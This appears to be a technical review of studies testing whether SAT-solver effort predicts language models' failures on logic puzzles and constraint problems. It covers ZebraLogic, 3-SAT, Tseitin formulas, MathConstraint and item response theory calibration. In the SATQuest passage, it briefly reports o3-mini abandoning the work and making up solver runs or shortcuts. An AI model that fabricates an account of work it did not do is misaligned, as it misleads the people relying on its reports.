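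AI models search for solutions in text even when told not to. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to translate problems into programs and leave the solving to the programs. They looked for passages in the reasoning where the AI model assigned, tested or ruled out values itself. In a seating puzzle, for example, trying Ann in chair 1 would count, but restating the rule that Ann sits left of Bob would not. Another AI model labelled the passages, and its labels matched a person's on 94% of a sample of paragraphs.

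Such passages appeared in 85% of the 2,000 pieces of reasoning and made up 24% of all tokens. On ZebraLogic puzzles, the AI models used an average of 532 tokens for solving on the smallest third of the grids and 4,148 on the largest third. The share of correct programs fell from 90% to 78%.

However, when Amonkar and colleagues compared different attempts at the same problem, 1,000 extra tokens of this solving were associated with a change in accuracy of only half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. One would expect this if difficult puzzles cause both the long search and the mistakes. The evidence is indirect, though, because the accuracy is that of the programs, most of which worked out the answer afresh.

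### ZebraLogic scores in 2026

The collapse above 20 conflicts was a limit of the AI models of early 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3-mini led the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking at 97.3% and an average of 90.3% for eight AI models.

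A score of 97.3% means 27 unsolved puzzles. Even if all 27 were in the hardest group of 200, the AI model solved at least 86% of that group, compared with a best score of 42.5% in the original tests. In the earlier illustration, cutting the rate of fatal mistakes from 2% to 0.1% would raise success at 100 conflicts from 13% to 90%. The number of conflicts at which AI models fail therefore has to be stated for a specific model. Also, 27 failures are too few to show much about how failure depends on effort.

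Skaisgiris and colleagues made ZebraExtreme, a harder set of 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes. They tested only fairly small AI models, with at most 30 billion parameters. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, solved none of the puzzles unaided, because it always reached the limit of 30,720 tokens before answering. When it translated the clues for a conventional solver and could correct its translation, it solved 84.75%.

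A token limit alone can make an AI model fail more often as solver effort rises. If a model needs 400 tokens per conflict and may write 4,096, it runs out after about ten conflicts, however well it reasons. When gpt-oss-20b translated puzzles in a single pass with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it solved only 8% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. With a limit of about 30,000, it solved 86% of the smaller ZebraExtreme puzzles, even though these are larger than the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. Testers should therefore report how many answers were cut off, much as they report how many solver runs reached the cutoff.

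### Small formulas near the 3-SAT threshold

If AI models fail because a problem requires search, they should do worst on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, where solvers work hardest. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested this with about 5,000 formulas of up to ten variables and densities from 1 to 11 clauses per variable. They presented each formula as a menu puzzle in which variables were dishes and clauses were guests. A guest was content if the order included at least one dish they liked or left out at least one they disliked. The AI model had to find an order that satisfied every guest or say that none existed.

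GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse near the threshold, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were on the easy formulas. Its reasoning often looked like a tree search with backtracking.

This curve is some of the best evidence that models fail more often as solver effort rises, because formula size can't easily explain it. Accuracy recovers above the threshold, even though formulas with the same number of variables keep getting longer as the density rises. If length alone caused the failures, accuracy would keep falling there.

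But guessing could produce the same curve. With ten variables, a random assignment has a 26% chance of satisfying the whole formula at a density of 1, but only a 0.3% chance at a density of 4.3. At high densities almost every formula is UNSAT, so an AI model can safely answer that there is no solution. Neither shortcut works near the threshold. Hazra and colleagues think that most of the AI models relied on shortcuts of this kind.

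Two further results support their explanation. The AI models other than R1 were more accurate when a larger share of assignments satisfied the formula, both near the threshold and away from it. They also did worse on 2-SAT near its threshold, although a fast algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula. R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT, and its accuracy on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas hardly depended on the share of satisfying assignments. Solver effort may therefore predict failures better for AI models that search than for those that guess.

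### Larger formulas and the bias toward "satisfiable"

With larger formulas, AI models' failures no longer follow the solver's easy-hard-easy curve. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested AI models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. The number of decisions MiniSat made rose and then fell as density increased, as usual. Most of the AI models were almost always right at a density of 3.5 and almost always wrong from 5.0 upwards, where MiniSat's decision count was already falling.

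This is because the models answered "satisfiable" to nearly everything, which is almost always correct at low densities and almost never correct at high ones. Only GPT-5 clearly became less likely to answer "satisfiable" as the density rose, and its answers shifted later and more gradually than the correct answers did. Hazra and colleagues' test penalizes answering "satisfiable" by default, because an AI model that claims a solution must also produce it.

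Zhang and colleagues also asked the AI models how many guesses and dead ends they had needed. The numbers they reported did not peak near the threshold. The models generated these numbers as text rather than by counting anything they had done, so the numbers can't replace a measurement of the reasoning itself.

To cancel out the bias, Zhang and colleagues paired UNSAT formulas with almost identical satisfiable ones, which they made by changing one part of one clause or deleting a clause. An AI model scores a point only if it classifies both formulas in a pair correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero, while guessing at random gives a pair score of 25% on average.

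Pair scores were close to 100% for the smallest formulas and fell as the number of variables rose. With 25 or more variables, AI models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20%. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished in time.

GPT-5 still did very well on 2-SAT pairs with 50 variables, so it could handle the same number of variables when the problem took less search, as the fourth premise predicts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 2-SAT clauses are also shorter and there is less text to keep track of.

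Random formulas of increasing density are therefore a poor test of the premise if the task is only to determine whether a solution exists. Verma avoided this problem by calculating the correlation on UNSAT formulas alone.

### Solver measurements in other benchmarks

*SATQuest* also lists conflicts and propagations as measures of difficulty, but its main comparison uses only decisions. The evaluation set has 140 pairs of formulas with 3 to 16 variables, and each pair has one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula. The AI models had to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, find a solution, satisfy as many clauses as possible, find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable, and find a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together.

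As the number of decisions rose, accuracy tended to fall and answers to get longer. But on the last two tasks, o3-mini's answers got shorter when the number of decisions was high. In these answers, it stopped working through the problem and made up solver runs or shortcuts. A short answer can therefore mean either that the problem was easy for the AI model or that the model stopped trying to solve it.

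AI models did worse on the tasks where solvers made more decisions. This is weak support, because a different solver handled each of the harder tasks, and a decision in one solver may not represent the same amount of work as a decision in another. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at finding a solution also dropped by 9% when the same formula was written in the format that solvers read instead of ordinary logical notation.

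Zhou and colleagues called the solver's running time on CombEval's counting problems an objective measure of intrinsic difficulty. It tracked AI models' performance for two of the three properties they varied, since adding items or constraints slowed the solver and made the models less accurate.

The third property was depth, the number of operations that build on one another. For example, choosing seven books from ten has a depth of one, and then choosing four of those seven raises the depth to two. Zhou and colleagues made 300 problems at each depth from one to four, always with ten items and no extra constraints. As depth increased, AI models got substantially worse, but the solver became slightly faster. Ranking the depths by the solver's running time would therefore give almost the reverse of the order that the AI models' results suggest.

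The solver can get through a chain of unconstrained choices with little searching, while an AI model has to work out each step and carry the result forward. Some mistakes also have little to do with search. Zhou and colleagues examined 208 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and found that it sometimes misread a constraint or failed to count the different orders of items placed side by side. With three such items, the ordering mistake alone makes the answer six times too small. The solver's conflict count might predict failures better than its running time, but only if the failures come from dead ends.

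### Separating effort from size

In most of these studies, the problems that take a solver more work are also bigger. *SATQuest* uses four clauses per variable, so its formulas grow from 12 clauses to 64 as the number of variables rises. In ZebraLogic, adding houses and attributes increases conflicts, but it also adds cells to fill in and usually clues to read. In CombEval, extra items and constraints also lengthen the text.

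A larger puzzle can lower accuracy even if it requires no more search. Suppose an AI model fills in each cell of a ZebraLogic grid correctly 95% of the time, whatever the puzzle, and its errors are independent. It would solve 81% of the two-by-two grids, which have four cells, but only 16% of the six-by-six grids, which have 36. Accuracy would then fall as conflicts rise, even if conflicts had no effect on accuracy.

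A partial correlation is one way to check for this. It estimates how closely two quantities are related among instances with the same value of a third. For accuracy (A), effort (E) and size (S), the formula is

r(A, E given S) = (r_AE − r_AS · r_ES) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_ES²))

where r_AE is the ordinary correlation between accuracy and effort, and the others follow the same pattern. Suppose, with invented values, that accuracy has a correlation of −0.70 with effort and −0.80 with size, and that effort and size have a correlation of 0.85.

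1. The part of the accuracy-effort correlation that size accounts for is −0.80 · 0.85 = −0.68.
2. Subtracting it leaves −0.70 + 0.68 = −0.02.
3. The square root is √(0.36 · 0.2775), or about 0.316.
4. The partial correlation is −0.02/0.316, or about −0.06.

The correlation of −0.70 between solver effort and accuracy is weaker evidence for solver effort than it looks, because it almost disappears when puzzle size is held constant. Size still predicts accuracy when effort is held constant, with a partial correlation of −0.54.

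Removing the influence of size understates how much effort matters if bigger puzzles are harder because they need more search. But if that were the only reason, the correlation between size and accuracy should be about −0.70 · 0.85, or −0.60. In the example it is −0.80, so size must also affect accuracy in some other way.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the correlation between effort and size were 0.75 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be −0.25 instead of −0.06. Noise also makes effort look like a weaker predictor relative to size, because a tester can count the cells exactly but can only estimate the typical number of conflicts. If a fifth of the variance in measured effort were random noise, correcting for it would change the partial correlation from −0.06 to about −0.12. Averaging over many seeds reduces this noise. The formula also assumes roughly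 straight-line relations, but accuracy often stays near 100%, drops quickly and then stays near zero.

Hazra and colleagues' curve and Yang and colleagues' correlations are the hardest to explain by problem size, but guessing may explain the curve, and the correlations concern output length. Studies designed to vary effort at a fixed size provide a better test, but the ZebraLogic results also allow a simple check. A tester can compare the 40 puzzles within each grid size, which have the same number of cells and differ only in their conflicts and clues, and then pool the results from the 25 sizes. Many sizes will contribute nothing, because the AI model will solve either all 40 puzzles or none of them. For Llama-3.1-405B, the informative sizes are mostly the small ones, and for an AI model that scores 97%, there may be hardly any.

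## Controlled tests that separate solver effort from size and wording

Comparing ZebraLogic puzzles of the same grid size keeps the number of cells fixed, but the tester can't control how much the puzzles differ in conflicts. A stronger test uses instances of nearly the same size that take a solver very different amounts of work. Verma built such a test from the two families of UNSAT formulas on which solver effort failed to predict three AI models' errors.

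### Expander and ladder formulas

Both families consist of Tseitin formulas, which have one variable for each edge of a graph. The hard family uses random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are usually expanders, and the easy family uses ladder graphs.

With 12 vertices, the random graph gives 18 variables and 48 clauses, or 2.67 clauses per variable. The ladder gives 16 variables and 40 clauses, or 2.5 per variable, because its four corner vertices have only two edges each. Length and clause density therefore give an AI model little basis for treating the two formulas differently. The table shows how the gap in Glucose's conflict counts widens with size.

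| Variables in the expander formula | Median conflicts, expander | Median conflicts, ladder | Ratio of mean conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 28.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 51.4 |

At 60 variables, the five other solvers needed between 32 and 227 times as many conflicts on the expander formulas. From 36 variables upwards, each of them needed at least 7 times as many.

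### Accuracy on the matched formulas

Verma gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 the same 243 formulas, with 12 to 30 variables, and asked only whether each was satisfiable. The set had 60 formulas from each of the families in the table below, plus three pigeonhole formulas.

| Family | Median conflicts at about 18 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
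| Expander (UNSAT) | 68.5 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder (UNSAT) | 20 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 (UNSAT) | 7.5 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, density 3 (satisfiable) | 0 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral did worse on the expander formulas, but Llama 4 did better, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. If solver effort predicted failure, every model would have done worse on them. The small pooled gap averages these opposite effects, so it doesn't describe any of the three models.

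Verma had decided to accept the prediction only if at least two of the three AI models showed a statistically solid gap of 20 points or more and correct answers became rarer as conflicts rose. No AI model met all the conditions. Across the UNSAT formulas, the correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of conflicts was +0.15, so the AI models did slightly better on formulas that took Glucose more work. The random UNSAT formulas probably contribute a lot to this correlation, since they were the easiest for Glucose but two of the three AI models got almost all of them wrong.

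### Guesses, abstentions and small formulas

Every expander and ladder formula is UNSAT, so an AI model's accuracy on them is how often it answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 called nearly every random formula satisfiable, whether it was or not, so it wasn't solving them. Its 53% accuracy on expanders may reflect little more than how those formulas look. Other tests have found the same bias toward "satisfiable". In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B gave that answer for 80% of UNSAT formulas.

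The experiment is therefore good evidence that solver effort doesn't predict how such AI models guess, but much weaker evidence about AI models that can solve the formulas. A better version would pair each formula with a satisfiable twin and give credit only for classifying both correctly, as Zhang and colleagues did with random formulas. Switching one vertex from odd to even makes an unsatisfiable Tseitin formula on a connected graph satisfiable.

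Many answers are also missing. Mistral gave no usable verdict on 29% of the formulas, including 58% of the satisfiable ones, and Verma counted the missing verdicts as errors. A fourth AI model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no usable verdict on 78%, so Verma left it out of the main results. Including it raises the pooled gap only from 1.7 to 2.5 points.

At 12 to 24 variables, close to the sizes the AI models were tested on, the gap in conflicts is only about 3.5-fold. The published ratios for the other five solvers start at 36 variables. A 3.5-fold gap could still matter a great deal to an AI model that actually searches. In the earlier illustration, with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each conflict, success would drop from 67% at 20 conflicts (the median for ladders with about 18 variables) to 25% at 68.5 (the median for expanders of that size). The small gap is therefore a reason to be cautious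 about the result, but it doesn't fully explain it away.

The families also aren't perfectly matched. The ladder's corners produce eight clauses with two parts, about a fifth of the total at these sizes, while every expander clause has three. The pattern of which variables share clauses differs too. An AI model could react to either feature without doing any search.

Asking for a proof along with the verdict would reduce the problem of lucky guesses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* does this for other logic problems, with proofs written in a small formal language that a program can check. On one of its proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%, so AI models that reason well can meet this requirement.

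None of Verma's three AI models is a reasoning model or among today's leaders. There appears to be no published replication with the leading models of late 2026. A replication could well come out differently, since Hazra and colleagues' results suggest that how much search a problem needs matters more for models that search than for those that guess.

In a preliminary study with a related design, *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) propose proof length as an explanation for why AI models fail on UNSAT formulas. They compare Tseitin formulas on different kinds of graph, with equal numbers of clauses. Some kinds remained substantially harder for AI models than others, so the number of clauses can't be the whole explanation. But as Verma points out, the formulas also differed in number of variables, clause widths and text length. Jiang and Cai compared whole families, and leave for future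 work whether a solver's effort on a single formula predicts the answer. They also found that overall accuracy often hides a strong bias towards one answer.

### Renaming variables and rewording rules

If solver effort captures what makes a formula hard for an AI model, then changes that don't alter the logic should hardly affect accuracy. Verma tested this on five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, making 15 new versions of each by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and their parts. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest proof.

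Llama 3.3 classified all five standard versions correctly, although Glucose's conflict counts on them ranged from 7 to 7,100. Its accuracy fell to 6.7% on the renumbered versions. Llama 4 got all five standard versions wrong and also scored 6.7% on the renumbered ones, where its only correct answers were on the smallest formula.

The obvious explanation is that Llama 3.3 recognised a famous formula in its usual layout. A second test partly supports this. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of satisfiable pigeonhole lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The difference was only two percentage points for Llama 4. The experiment shows that layout alone can change a model's answer, but it used too few base formulas (five) and AI models (two) to show how common such recognition is.

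Rewording has similar effects on stronger AI models. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on reasoning problems whose rules had been rewritten using standard logical equivalences. For example, "if Ann comes, Bob comes" becomes "Ann doesn't come or Bob comes". Between 21% and 38% of answers changed, depending on the model, and accuracy fell by up to 20 points. The share of changed answers was about 20 percentage points lower when the original question was simply asked again.

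Both sentences about Ann and Bob translate into the same clause, (not Ann or Bob), so a solver would do identical work on them. A difficulty value based on solver effort therefore can't reflect this variation. One remedy is to test every instance in several wordings and average the results, much as one averages solver effort over seeds.

### Tokens spent on hard and easy formulas

Even if solver effort doesn't predict an AI model's verdict on a formula, it might still predict the length of the model's output, so Verma counted output tokens. Llama 3.3 used a median of 555 tokens on expander formulas and 557 on ladders. Llama 4 used fewer tokens on expanders than on ladders, and Mistral showed no clear difference.

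Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, used a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders with a limit of 16,384, the opposite of what solver effort would suggest. When Verma tried larger formulas with twice the limit, Nemotron used more tokens on the expanders (19,976 against 17,889), but with only 24 usable answers per family, the difference could easily be chance. At the lower limit, Nemotron ran out of tokens every time it attempted a verdict on a random UNSAT formula, even though Glucose needed fewer conflicts for these than for any other UNSAT family.

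These medians leave out the answers that reached the limit. At the lower limit, those were about a quarter of the answers with a token count. As with solver runs, dropping the cut-off cases removes the hardest ones, so the true medians are higher and their order could change.

The result contrasts with the strong correlations Yang and colleagues found between conflicts and output length, but they used newer AI models and averaged over groups of puzzles. Their puzzles also have solutions that an AI model can find by filling in cells one at a time, while Verma's formulas require a proof that no solution exists. Yang and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to puzzles that can be filled in this way, so Verma's token counts don't rule out a link between conflicts and output length for those puzzles.

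### Formulas that any solver finds easy

Tests can also keep solver effort very low while varying other features of the problem. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* using 2-SAT, which a simple algorithm solves quickly even for very long formulas. They tested seven AI models with 14 to 120 billion parameters on ten formulas per setting, each in six wordings.

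Their UNSAT formulas are chains of implications. In a short one, a implies b, b implies not a, not a implies c, and c implies a. The first two implications rule out a being true, and the last two rule out a being false. A longer chain has more steps, but a CDCL solver still needs just two conflicts. Its first guess on the chain leads to a contradiction by unit propagation, from which the solver learns the value of a. Propagating that value produces the final contradiction. The table shows how often four of the AI models answered correctly.

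| Clauses | Conflicts | Qwen3-Next-80B | gpt-oss-120b | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| 20 | 2 | 97% | 93% | 65% | 42% |
| 50 | 2 | 82% | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 100 | 2 | 77% | 40% | 45% | 0% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the chains get longer, while the number of conflicts stays the same. The token limit can't explain the drop for gpt-oss-120b, because none of its answers were cut off. Counting propagations would rank the formulas correctly by difficulty, but only because longer chains contain more variables.

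Conflict counts can even put formulas of the same length in the wrong order of difficulty. Some of the satisfiable formulas consist of groups of variables that must all be equal or opposite to one another. A CDCL solver never reaches a conflict on these, because each guess correctly fixes a whole group. Other formulas contain variables with only one possible value, forced by pairs of clauses such as (x or a) and (x or not a). The solver can hit one conflict for each of these variables if it first guesses the wrong value. With 50 clauses, gpt-oss-120b found a valid solution for 98% of the formulas with forced values and only 8% of those with linked groups.

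Within the first kind of formula, the number of decisions a solver makes would predict difficulty somewhat better. A solver needs roughly one guess per group, and the AI models did worse when there were more groups for the same number of clauses. However, formulas with more groups also have more variables, so size could again be the cause.

Presentation mattered in this study too. Fixed sentence patterns about parties, doors or teams gave similar results, but turning the clauses into a detective, spy or heist story lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Shuffling the clauses also changed the results, and it helped on the formulas with groups. The researchers suspect that clauses listed next to each other had led the AI models to settle on a wrong structure too early.

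### Solver time in MathConstraint

The studies so far used formulas that don't occur outside tests. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested stronger AI models on a broader range of tasks, such as completing Latin squares, colouring graphs and scheduling golfers so that no two play together more than once. The AI model has to give a valid solution or state that none exists, and a program checks the answer.

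The benchmark has an easy release with 266 instances and a hard one with 329. The median solver time was 0.20 seconds on the easy release and 2.52 seconds on the hard one. The six leading AI models had accuracies of 72.6% to 87.6% on the easy release and 18.5% to 66.9% on the hard one. Solver effort appears to track difficulty between the releases, but it predicts little within the hard release, where the logarithm of solver time has a correlation of only −0.15 with accuracy and accounts for about 2% of the variation between instances.

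One reason may be that the measurement doesn't meet the standards for solver effort. Pati and colleagues chose a solver to suit each type of problem and recorded time in seconds, so three seconds may reflect different amounts of effort for two types. They also mixed 39 problem types, some much harder for AI models than others. Average accuracy was 61% on the problems about constructing graphs and 29% on the rest. Mixing satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances also adds noise. For example, gpt-oss-120b was right on 95% of the unsatisfiable instances and 15% of the satisfiable ones. A tester could check for a stronger relation by computing the correlation within each problem type, separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances.

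The easy release also has instances with part of the solution filled in, which can save a solver work. All twelve AI models in the study did worse on these than on the other satisfiable instances. GPT-5.5 solved 76% of them and 95% of the others. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a count of search steps, but the filled-in values may not be the cause, because the two sets contain different instances.

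### Selecting instances that an AI model failed

Pati and colleagues admitted an instance to the hard release only if at least one of the six leading AI models failed it. This rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to separate strong AI models, but it affects both findings.

The filter lowers accuracy even if the instances are no harder to begin with. The six AI models averaged 82% on the easy release. If all six solved the same 55% of the instances, removing those would lower the average to (0.82 − 0.55)/0.45, or 60%, with no change in solver time. If they all solved the same 67%, the average would drop to about 45%, close to the actual 44% on the hard release. That much overlap is just possible, since the weakest of the six solved 72.6%. The filter could therefore account for much of the drop, and the hard release's new problem types may account for some of the rest.

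The same filter can hide a real relation between effort and accuracy. Suppose every AI model solves 80 of 100 instances with low solver effort and 20 of 100 with high solver effort, and average accuracy on the remaining instances in each group is 50%. Accuracy is then 90% for low effort and 60% for high effort. After the filter removes the instances that every AI model solves, accuracy is 50% for both.

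So the fall between releases, which seems to support solver effort, and the correlation of −0.15, which seems to count against it, are both weaker evidence than they look. Measuring both on all candidate instances, before the filter, would be a fairer test.

### Access to code and solvers

Pati and colleagues also let the AI models write and run Python code, with SAT and SMT solvers available, for up to eight rounds. The last column of the table shows how many answers would have been correct if the same runs had stopped after four rounds.

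| AI model | Easy release | Hard release | Hard release with tools | With tools, four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 66.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 24.9% | 62.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 70.5% | 33.7% |

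Tools raised the average of these six by 28 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 52 points, probably because it ran without extended reasoning and so had the most to gain from using code to search. But gpt-oss-120b fell from 39.5% to 36.5% with tools. The four-round figures somewhat understate what the models can do, since nobody told them how many rounds they had.

With a solver available, an AI model mostly has to translate the problem correctly. If solver time measures how much search the model would otherwise do itself, giving it a solver should weaken the correlation between solver time and accuracy. The correlation was −0.14 with tools, almost the same as without them. But because it was already so weak without tools, this comparison can't show much.

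A difficulty value should also depend on whether the AI model can call a solver. If it can, an instance that takes the solver two seconds is about as hard for the model as one that takes ten, as long as both finish within the time limit. In MathConstraint, that limit was 15 seconds per call by default and 60 at most, so solver time matters mainly for the slowest instances.

### Range restriction

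A weak correlation can also mean that the instances differ too little in effort. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a tester keeps only instances within a narrow band of effort, the correlation changes from r to

r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

where u is the standard deviation of log effort in the narrow set divided by its standard deviation in the full set. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout, and selection by effort alone.

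Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy and log effort correlate at −0.60 across a wide range of puzzles, and a tester keeps a set with 30% of the original spread.

1. The numerator is −0.60 · 0.30 = −0.18.
2. Under the square root, 1 − 0.36 + 0.36 · 0.09 = 0.6724, and its root is 0.82.
3. The new correlation is −0.18/0.82, or about −0.22.

Solver effort now accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, down from 36%, but a tenfold increase in effort still lowers accuracy by as much as before. The share fell only because the remaining puzzles differ less in effort, while everything else about them varies as much as it did.

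A test within one ZebraLogic grid size might find only a weak correlation between conflicts and accuracy, even though accuracy falls steeply across the whole set, because puzzles of the same size vary less in conflicts. A narrow range may also explain why Llama 3.3 and Mistral showed only moderate gaps in Verma's test, where the families differed about 3.5-fold in effort. Larger formulas would widen the range, but Verma avoided them because the AI models' accuracy on them approaches its floor.

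Range restriction is a poor explanation for the weak correlation within MathConstraint's hard release. For it to shrink a correlation of −0.60 to −0.15, u would have to be about 0.2, meaning that solver times in the full set would have five times the hard release's spread on a logarithmic scale. But the hard release already has a wide spread. Its slowest 1% of instances take at least 259 times as long as the median, compared with 59 times in the easy release. A full set with five times that spread would include instances that take a solver tens of thousands of years. The admission filter is a more likely cause. The formula doesn't cover its effect because the filter selects instances by the AI models' failures, not by solver effort.

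Range restriction also can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one. It doesn't explain why Llama 4 did better on the expander formulas, or why correct answers became slightly more common as conflicts rose. In the chains of implications, effort was constant while one AI model's accuracy fell from 83% to zero, so something other than the number of conflicts must have made the longer chains harder.

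## Setting a benchmark's difficulty levels with solver effort

If AI models fail more often on puzzles on which a solver runs into more conflicts, a tester can use conflict counts to sort the puzzles into easy, medium and hard. The fifth premise is stronger because it requires a scale on which a puzzle's conflict count predicts how likely a particular AI model is to solve it, even if the puzzle is harder than any the model has tried.

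### Item response theory

Item response theory provides the usual formula for such a scale. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An AI model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The discrimination parameter a determines how quickly the success rate changes as the gap between ability and difficulty changes. With a = 1, an AI model succeeds 73% of the time on a task one unit below its ability and 27% of the time on a task one unit above it. With a = 2, the rates are 88% and 12%.

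The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding five to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slope a. The tester therefore has to fix two values. Ho and colleagues, who apply the formula to whole benchmarks, set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

METR's time horizon comes from the same formula. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) sets b to the logarithm of human time and θ to the logarithm of the AI model's time horizon. The difficulties therefore do not depend on the AI models' results, and solver effort could replace human time.

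### Effort as a predictor of difficulty

Simply setting b equal to the logarithm of effort would ignore everything else that makes a puzzle hard. A more realistic formula is

b = β0 + β1 · log₁₀ E + β2 · size + family term + residual

Here β1 is how much a tenfold increase in effort adds to the difficulty. Size could be the number of cells or words. The family term raises or lowers the difficulty of all tasks of one type, such as all Sudokus, and the residual is the part of an individual task's difficulty left over after the other terms.

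Psychologists developed the original version, the linear logistic test model, in the 1970s. It has no residual, so it gives tasks with the same features the same difficulty, though their actual difficulties usually differ. Later versions, called explanatory item response models, add a random residual and estimate its typical size.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a model of this kind to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their predictor was human time, but a tester could substitute conflict counts without changing the rest of the model. They also replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend but never falls. The fitted curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,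 though both are tenfold increases. The curve for conflict counts could also have a flat stretch, so a tester should plot difficulty against log effort before relying on a single β1.

The fit should account for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, the AI models would have got all right or all wrong in about 60% of the sets of attempts at one task. Nguyen and Fithian found that they did so in 83%. Eight attempts at one puzzle therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight puzzles, so a tester with a limited budget should usually add puzzles rather than attempts.

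### A worked calibration

Suppose a tester runs several AI models on puzzles of one size and type. The fitted difficulties are b = 0 for puzzles with 100 conflicts and b = 2 for puzzles with 10,000. These two anchors are enough to draw a line:

1. Log effort rises from 2 to 4 while difficulty rises from 0 to 2, so β1 = 1.
2. For the line to pass through the first anchor, β0 must be −2.
3. A puzzle with 100,000 conflicts has a log effort of 5, so its predicted difficulty is −2 + 5 = 3.

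With a = 1, an AI model of ability 3 should solve such a puzzle half the time. A residual of one unit would make the puzzle's true difficulty 2 or 4, and the chance of success 73% or 27%. The prediction is therefore imprecise for one puzzle, but it can still be good for a batch. If half the puzzles are one unit easier than predicted and half are one unit harder, the AI model solves 50% of them on average.

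For a stronger AI model with an ability of 4, the line predicts 73% success, but the model's success rates on the two halves of the batch are 88% and 50%, or 69% overall. Residuals pull average success rates towards 50%, so a tester who leaves them out will make the success curve too shallow for individual puzzles.

Residuals can be much larger than one unit. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% success would be about right for the group as a whole but badly wrong for most of the tasks in it.

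The prediction at 100,000 conflicts also lies outside the anchors, which magnifies errors in them. It equals 1.5 times the upper anchor's difficulty minus 0.5 times the lower one's. If each anchor has an independent standard error of 0.3, the prediction's standard error is 0.3 · √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 0.47. Halfway between the anchors, at 1,000 conflicts, it would be only 0.21. Both figures assume that the line is straight, which can't be checked with two anchors because a straight line fits any two points. Five or six levels of effort would be a sensible minimum.

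### Added value over size and text length

Adding effort to the formula will nearly always improve the fit a little, even if effort is irrelevant. A tester should therefore fit the formula with and without log E, keeping size, text length and task family in both versions, and compare the two versions' predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

It is best to test predictions on whole families left out of the fit, since tasks in one family can be nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. If size and text length alone score 0.180 and adding effort lowers this to 0.179, the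 improvement hardly justifies the solver runs.

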